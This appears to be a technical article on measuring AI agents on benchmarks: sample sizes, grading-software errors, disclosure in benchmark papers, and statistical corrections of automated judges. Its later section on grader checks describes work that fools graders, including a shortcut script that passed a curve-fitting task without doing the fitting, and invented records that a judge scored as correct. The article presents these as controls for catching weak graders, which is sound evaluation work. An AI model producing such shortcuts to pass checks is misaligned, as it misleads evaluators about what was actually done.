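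| Test set | Items | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average Microsoft translation test set | 1,017 sentences | 1.6 points |
| USACO | 307 tasks | 2.9 points |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects | 3.2 points |
| GDPval, public part | 220 tasks | 3.4 points |
| FrontierCode | 150 tasks | 4.1 points |
| tau-bench, airline part | 50 tasks | 7.1 points |
| AssistantBench | 33 tasks | 8.7 points |

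Running the agents often costs less than preparing the tasks and grading the work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that HAL's first 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. One FrontierCode task takes more than 40 hours to prepare, and grading one model on GDPval takes about a year of an expert's time. With 400 expert hours, a team can grade 400 deliverables at an hour each or 50 at eight hours each. In the earlier example, going from 400 deliverables to 50 raises the standard error from 0.022 to 0.063.

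The sizes and costs are published, but the effect of task length on them is an inference, and the relationship is loose. For example, the Remote Labor Index has slightly more projects than GDPval has public tasks, although its projects take people about four times as long.

Longer tasks probably also make results vary more from run to run. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It would complete 90 percent of ten-step tasks but only 37 percent of hundred-step tasks, and the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result would rise from 0.29 to 0.48. The effect may be smaller for real agents, which can notice and repair mistakes. None of the studies discussed here tested the effect by varying task length alone.

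The evidence on grading is also indirect, because RuVerBench's long trajectories and shorter reports differed in more than length. Long tasks allow more valid solutions, so a test or rubric based on one solution is likely to reject more of them. If these rejections lower every agent's score equally, they add to the bias that all agents share. Otherwise, they can change the ranking.

### When more tasks do not help

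The number of tasks a leaderboard needs depends on what it ranks. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy and colleagues separated the two using results from HAL. For ranking the models themselves, the reliability of one benchmark is

σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/n + σ_MS²/s + σ_E²/(ns)),

where n is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. The lasting differences between models have variance σ_M². The other terms measure how well particular models suit particular tasks (σ_MT²) or scaffolds (σ_MS²), and the variation that remains (σ_E²). As n grows, σ_MS²/s stays the same.

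Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete agents but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10. For the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Each benchmark's estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two or three scaffolds. Still, a leaderboard that tests each model with one scaffold cannot separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

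If the aim is to rank models on agent work in general, drawing tasks from more benchmarks helps more than adding tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, while running every task costs over $47,000. These estimates apply to rankings. Hardy and colleagues found the scores themselves much less reliable.

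### Episodes that nobody graded

HAL's results for tau-bench's airline tasks seemed to show that a general-purpose scaffold lowers accuracy. Across nine models and the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, agents using HAL's Generalist scaffold passed 30 percent of their episodes (single attempts at a task), 13 percentage points less than agents using Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark. With about 530 Generalist episodes, the gap looked too large to be due to chance.

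It came from the grading software, as Liu (2026) found in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, an audit published in November. The benchmark grades an episode only after the agent calls a tool that ends it, or after the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and quit before either happened. The grader ran on only 51 percent of Generalist's episodes, but on 98 percent of Tool-Calling's, and HAL recorded the ungraded episodes as failures.

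Liu replayed the recorded actions and applied the benchmark's rule to the ungraded episodes. Generalist's pass rate rose to 43 percent, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that only required looking something up, where the rule passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the rate rose from 28 to 33 percent, and all 23 newly passed episodes contained the necessary change. After this correction, the two scaffolds do about equally well under the rule, but it may still pass too many episodes from both.

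Reporting the number of graded episodes would have shown that the gap was false. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) separates failures from episodes that the grader could not score, and reports the average twice, counting the unscored episodes first as failures and then as successes. For Generalist, this would have given a range of roughly 30 to 79 percent, which is too wide to support any conclusion about the scaffold.

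Liu also re-graded saved trajectories from tau2-bench with different versions of the benchmark's grading software. One correct, publicly announced fix moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Another version misidentified how four files had been recorded, and it rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the software reported them as ordinary results. A leaderboard that mixes scores from different versions can therefore reorder agents even when the agents are the same.

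HAL's maintainers confirmed the grading problem within five weeks and added a warning to the leaderboard. They also confirmed that HAL had counted some model calls twice, which doubled the reported token use in 70 of 134 runs. By early November they had not changed the archived numbers. Liu audited only two leaderboards, so the findings do not show how common such errors are elsewhere.

### What benchmark papers disclose

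Readers can check for such errors only if they know how a team ran and graded its agents. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began looking into this after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. The two reports used different scaffolds, and neither gave enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) covers eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older single-answer benchmarks. An auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for its description of the benchmark version and grader, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost, and the types of failure. The scaffold category did not apply to the older benchmarks.

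The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA lowest, at 0.20. None of the eight reported the tokens, time or money used to run the agents, and none identified the exact software environment in a way that later updates could not change.

One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another auditor could reasonably change several scores. The sample is small and covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not later reports of results on them. A careful paper can score low because it leaves out information, and a high score does not guarantee correct results. HAL published full trajectories and still had the grading error, but the trajectories let Liu find it without running any agents.

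## Correcting automatic scores with a small number of expert grades

A team that uses an automatic judge on hundreds of deliverables may only be able to pay experts to grade a few dozen. Those expert grades are often too few to score an agent precisely on their own, but they can be enough to estimate the error in the judge's average score and correct it.

### The basic correction

Suppose a judge scores all N of an agent's deliverables, and experts also score a random n of them. The corrected score is

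(average judge score on all N) + (average of expert score minus judge score on the n).

Its variance is approximately

σ_J²/N + σ_D²/n,

where σ_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores, and σ_D is that of the differences between the expert's and the judge's scores for the same deliverable.

Suppose an agent completes 500 tasks and the judge's scores average 71 out of 100. Experts grade 50 of the deliverables and score them an average of 6 points lower than the judge, so the corrected score is 65. If the standard deviation is 20 for the judge's scores (σ_J) and 12 for the differences between judge and expert scores (σ_D), the variance of the corrected score is 400/500 + 144/50 = 3.68, and its standard error is 1.9 points. The mean of the 50 expert grades alone, with a standard deviation of 20, would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and reducing that to 1.9 would take about 109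 grades. Judging 5,000 deliverables instead of 500 would lower the corrected score's standard error only to 1.7, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 differences.

The deliverables that experts grade have to be sampled at random because the judge's error may depend on the kind of work. Suppose the judge is right about 400 plain deliverables and overrates 100 polished ones by 30 points, which makes its average 6 points too high. Experts who choose plain deliverables because they are quicker to check will find no error. Experts who check only the highest scores will see mostly polished work and subtract far too much from the average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, state formally that the selection of deliverables for expert grading must not depend on their quality or on the judge's verdict. A team can still sample some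 kinds of work more heavily if it sets the proportions in advance and weights the results to match.

Each agent also needs its own correction. Suppose a second agent writes plainly, so the judge scores it correctly at 68. Subtracting 6 points from both agents' scores would put the first agent ahead, 65 to 62, but correcting each score separately puts the second ahead, 68 to 65. If both corrected scores have a standard error of 1.9 points, the standard error of this 3-point difference is about 2.7, so 50 expert grades per agent can't establish which agent is better. Having experts grade both agents on the same tasks would help somewhat.

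### From control variates to prediction-powered inference

The idea comes from simulation, where a control variate is an easily computed quantity with a known average that helps to estimate the average of a quantity that is harder to compute. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied control variates to automatic metrics. It combined 10,000 crowd workers' judgments of computer-written summaries and answers with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words. The correction reduced the number of human judgments needed for a given precision by only 7 to 13 percent.

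A cleverer formula would not have helped much, because Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance. Their result implies that the share of human grades saved is

ρ² / (1 + γ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average grade that many raters would give each output. Rater noise, γ, is the variance of individual grades around that average, divided by the variance of the averages across outputs.

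| Correlation ρ | γ = 1 | γ = 0.36 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 47% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 74% | 100% |

A metric that correlates weakly with human ratings predicts little about them, so people still have to supply most of the information. For one question-answering system, ROUGE's correlation with human judgments was 0.31. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 56 percent were correct but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE, often because they were worded differently from the reference.

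Rater noise limits the saving because even a perfect metric cannot predict one rater's random deviations. When raters scored the overall quality of a summary, γ was 1.00. When they instead corrected the summary and Chaganty and colleagues counted the edits, γ was 0.36. Lower rater noise is another advantage of post-editing, although it cost about $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15 for an overall score.

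The formula also gives a rough estimate for GDPval, because ρ²/(1 + γ) is the squared correlation between the metric and a single rater. If verdicts split evenly and there are no ties, that correlation equals the chance-corrected agreement, which was 0.31 for GDPval's automated grader. The saving would then be about 10 percent, no better than in 2018. Even a grader that predicted exactly how experts would split on each deliverable would save only about 42 percent, because experts agree so little.

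In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues published a more general method, prediction-powered inference (PPI). It accepts predictions from any model in place of a metric, and the basic correction above is its simplest form. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

(average expert score on the n) + λ × (average judge score on all N − average judge score on the n).

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic correction, and setting λ = 0 uses only the expert grades. For a simple average, PPI++ is essentially the control variates estimator again. The weight λ matters when the judge is poor. If the correlation between judge and expert scores in the 500-task example were only 0.3, and both had a standard deviation of 20, the basic correction would have a standard error of 3.5 points, which is worse than the 2.8 from expert grades alone. With the best weight, the standard error would be 2.7.

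### Correcting pass rates

For pass-or-fail grades, a team can instead take the earlier formula for the reported pass rate and solve it for the true rate. If R is the reported rate,

p = (R + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The Rogan-Gladen correction, developed in 1978 for disease screening tests, uses a judge's sensitivity and specificity to correct its pass rate. If a judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 80 percent and passes 55 percent of the work, the true pass rate is (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 50 percent.

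The correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp is close to 1, because it divides by a number close to zero. In the table, both judges produce a rate of 55 percent when the true rate is 50 percent, but the weak judge has 60 percent sensitivity and 50 percent specificity, so its Se + Sp is only 1.1.

| Estimate of specificity | Corrected rate, good judge | Corrected rate, weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points too low | 46% | 0% |
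| Exactly right | 50% | 50% |
| 5 points too high | 53% | 67% |

Errors of this size are normal. A specificity estimate based on 50 bad deliverables has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the correction to language models and added a confidence interval. The approximate variance is

[R(1 − R)/N + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

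where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good deliverables with human labels. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent that passes 30 percent of the work, getting the interval below 10 points takes about 200 labels, however much work the judge grades. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten good and ten bad examples, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

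On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chat replies, the method reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models when GPT-4.1 mini was the judge. But for each of the seven judges tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, averaging the same number of human labels would have given a more precise result. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 percent before the correction can be more precise than averaging human labels alone.

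Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen with the same labels in large samples, and they found the same in simulations. The next table applies the variance formulas to two judges of agent work, assuming that half the work is actually good and that the number of judge grades is unlimited. It shows how many expert grades alone would give the same precision as 100 expert grades combined with the judge's grades.

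| Method | ShellBench's judge (Se 92%, Sp 84%) | Im's main judge (Se 97%, Sp 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 139 | about 1 |
| Basic correction | 211 | 90 |
| PPI++ | 239 | 101 |

An automatic judge that scores specific rubric items well can more than double the value of expert grades. With Im's judge, PPI++ adds almost nothing but does no harm, while Rogan-Gladen makes the expert grades nearly useless.

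Rogan-Gladen does have the advantage, which Lee and colleagues emphasise, that it can use labels from a set with a different share of good work. The judge with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 80 percent gives a pass rate 5 points too high on a set where half the work is good. On a harder benchmark where 20 percent is good, it passes 34 percent, which is 14 points too high. Subtracting the 5 points measured on the first set leaves 9 points of error, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct rate, (0.34 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 20 percent. But this works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets.

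### What happens when systems share a correction

That condition often fails when the sets come from different systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
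|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared correction | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate corrections | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate corrections | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Se + Sp − 1) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The raw verdicts wrongly favoured Qwen, and applying a shared correction more than doubled the error. The corrected 95 percent confidence interval for Gemma's score minus Qwen's was −49 to −19 points, which wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections for each model gave an interval of −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which was better. PPI++ correctly favoured Gemma but overstated its lead, and its interval of 6 to 24 points narrowly missed the true value.

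Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals. If these rates are low or differ between systems, a team should weaken its conclusion instead of looking for an estimator that gives a better-looking result. This precaution can fail too. On the maths questions, the judge's error rates for the two models did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction still produced a clear winner in what was almost a tie.

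### Uses on larger data and on agents

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether remarks from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, across 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A classifier this accurate makes the correction stable, but the share of similar pairs is still hard to estimate when they are rare. If GPT-5.4 called 10 percent of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8 percent. Two more errors on the 94 dissimilar pairs would lower that to about 6 percent, and two fewer would raise it to about 10 percent.

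In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge grading agents that carry out transactions for customers caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch it reported no defects, although people confirmed 23. The Rogan-Gladen correction fails on that batch because it has no reported defects to scale up, so it estimates zero or fewer. The basic correction would still work if people had checked a random sample, but the estimate would come entirely from their grades.

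Most of the evidence that these corrections help comes from summaries, exam answers and chat replies. The savings calculated here for the long agent tasks in GDPval and ShellBench are projections from published agreement rates, so a benchmark team would need to check them on its own data.

### Checks before scoring begins

Correcting an average score does not correct the individual grades, and it takes expert time for every system. Finding a broken grader before any agent runs takes less effort. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) recommends control submissions, which are deliverables of known quality, and a pilot that compares the judge's grades with people's. Steunebrink also recommends that domain experts write or specify the tasks, and that benchmarks report diagnostic results as well as an average. These precautions are needed because more than half of the ten open-source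 agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed in 2025 had flaws in how their tasks were implemented.

The simplest controls are a reference solution, which must pass, and an empty submission, which must fail. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) used both on 580 coding tasks. Every reference solution passed, but so did one empty submission, so the researchers removed that task. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an agent writes the benchmark tasks, and each task's reference solution must pass the real grader before the task is admitted.

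Bad submissions used to test a grader are harder to catch when they look like real work. Shahidi and colleagues tested their grader on 142 coding tasks with several kinds of bad submission. It rejected every change that only added a comment, was written for another task, or was padded to the right length. When they submitted only the first half of the files in the human solution, it passed between 8 and 28 percent of the submissions. Someone has to read the submissions that passed, since half the files may occasionally be enough to solve the task.

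Another good control is work with the right form but false content. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a data-collection task for which researchers invented 2,345 records with plausible values. The benchmark's judge gave the invented records the same total score as the correct ones, and the same score on each of its six criteria.

An agent can also get the right answer without doing the assigned work. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, describes a task in which agents fit curves to the peaks in laboratory measurements and report a ratio. A script that only read the peak heights got the ratio right on all eight test cases, so the guide's writers added a check on the fitted curves.

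Different experts should solve the same task without seeing one another's work, and the grader should accept every sound result. For the sales task, the revenue, volume and customer memos should all pass. In *Beyond Task Success*, people independently solved the tasks from start to finish, and their solutions helped determine what evidence the grader checks for, though agents can still combine tools differently. Accepting three good solutions to a single task is weak evidence that the grader will accept others, because a grader that rejects half of all good work would still accept all three one time in eight. But if a grader accepts one alternative solution for each of 100 tasks, its false-fail rate on such solutions is probably below 3 percent.

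In pilot grading, people and the automatic judge grade the same small batch, and then the people discuss the disagreements and revise the rubric. Peng and colleagues audited 300 rubrics before building RuVerBench, and after a pilot they trained the annotators further and rewrote the guidelines to prevent the errors they had seen. The final check should use agent work from outside the pilot batch, because a rubric revised to fit one batch will look better on that batch than elsewhere. *AgencyBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.93 between its judge and four experts on 50 held-out tasks. Agreement that high leaves little to correct on similar tasks, but 50 tasks are too few to rule out that the judge misgrades work in one agent's style.

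Once scoring starts, a person should review every failure that the grader attributes to an unusual approach, such as a different measure of sales or a missing function name. Reviewers can also tell these failures from others by reading the trajectories. In the Hugging Face example, 11 of one model's 13 failures had no output file, and the other two had a bad fit.

Reviewing only failures can raise scores but never lower them. If reviewers overturn 30 failures in a set of 500 verdicts, the pass rate rises by 6 points and every false pass remains. The team should therefore review some passes too, and use the same review rule for all systems. If the team changes the rubric because of the review, the judge has to regrade everything before the team draws its random sample for the correction.

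### Problems that expert grades cannot fix

The correction moves the judge's average towards the experts' average, even when the judge was right. Suppose the judge recalculates growth from the sales file and gives the flawed memo 40 points, while experts who never open the file give it 80. The correction adds points for work like this. A larger expert sample makes the wrong result look more certain, because the confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. The team can find errors the experts miss by giving them, as well as the judge, control submissions with planted errors.

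An unclear task causes a different problem, because there may be no single correct score to estimate. One question in the study by Chaganty and colleagues was "what is a pothole", and "pothole" can mean a hole in a road or a geological feature. Whether an answer was correct depended on which source text the rater compared it with. The researchers could count an answer as correct if any text supported it, or average the judgments over all the texts, but these are different measures.

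Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about unusual cases, and recommends using tests to resolve the ambiguity. Tests resolve it only for people who can read them, so when the tests are hidden, the team has to state the intended interpretation in the task or accept both interpretations.
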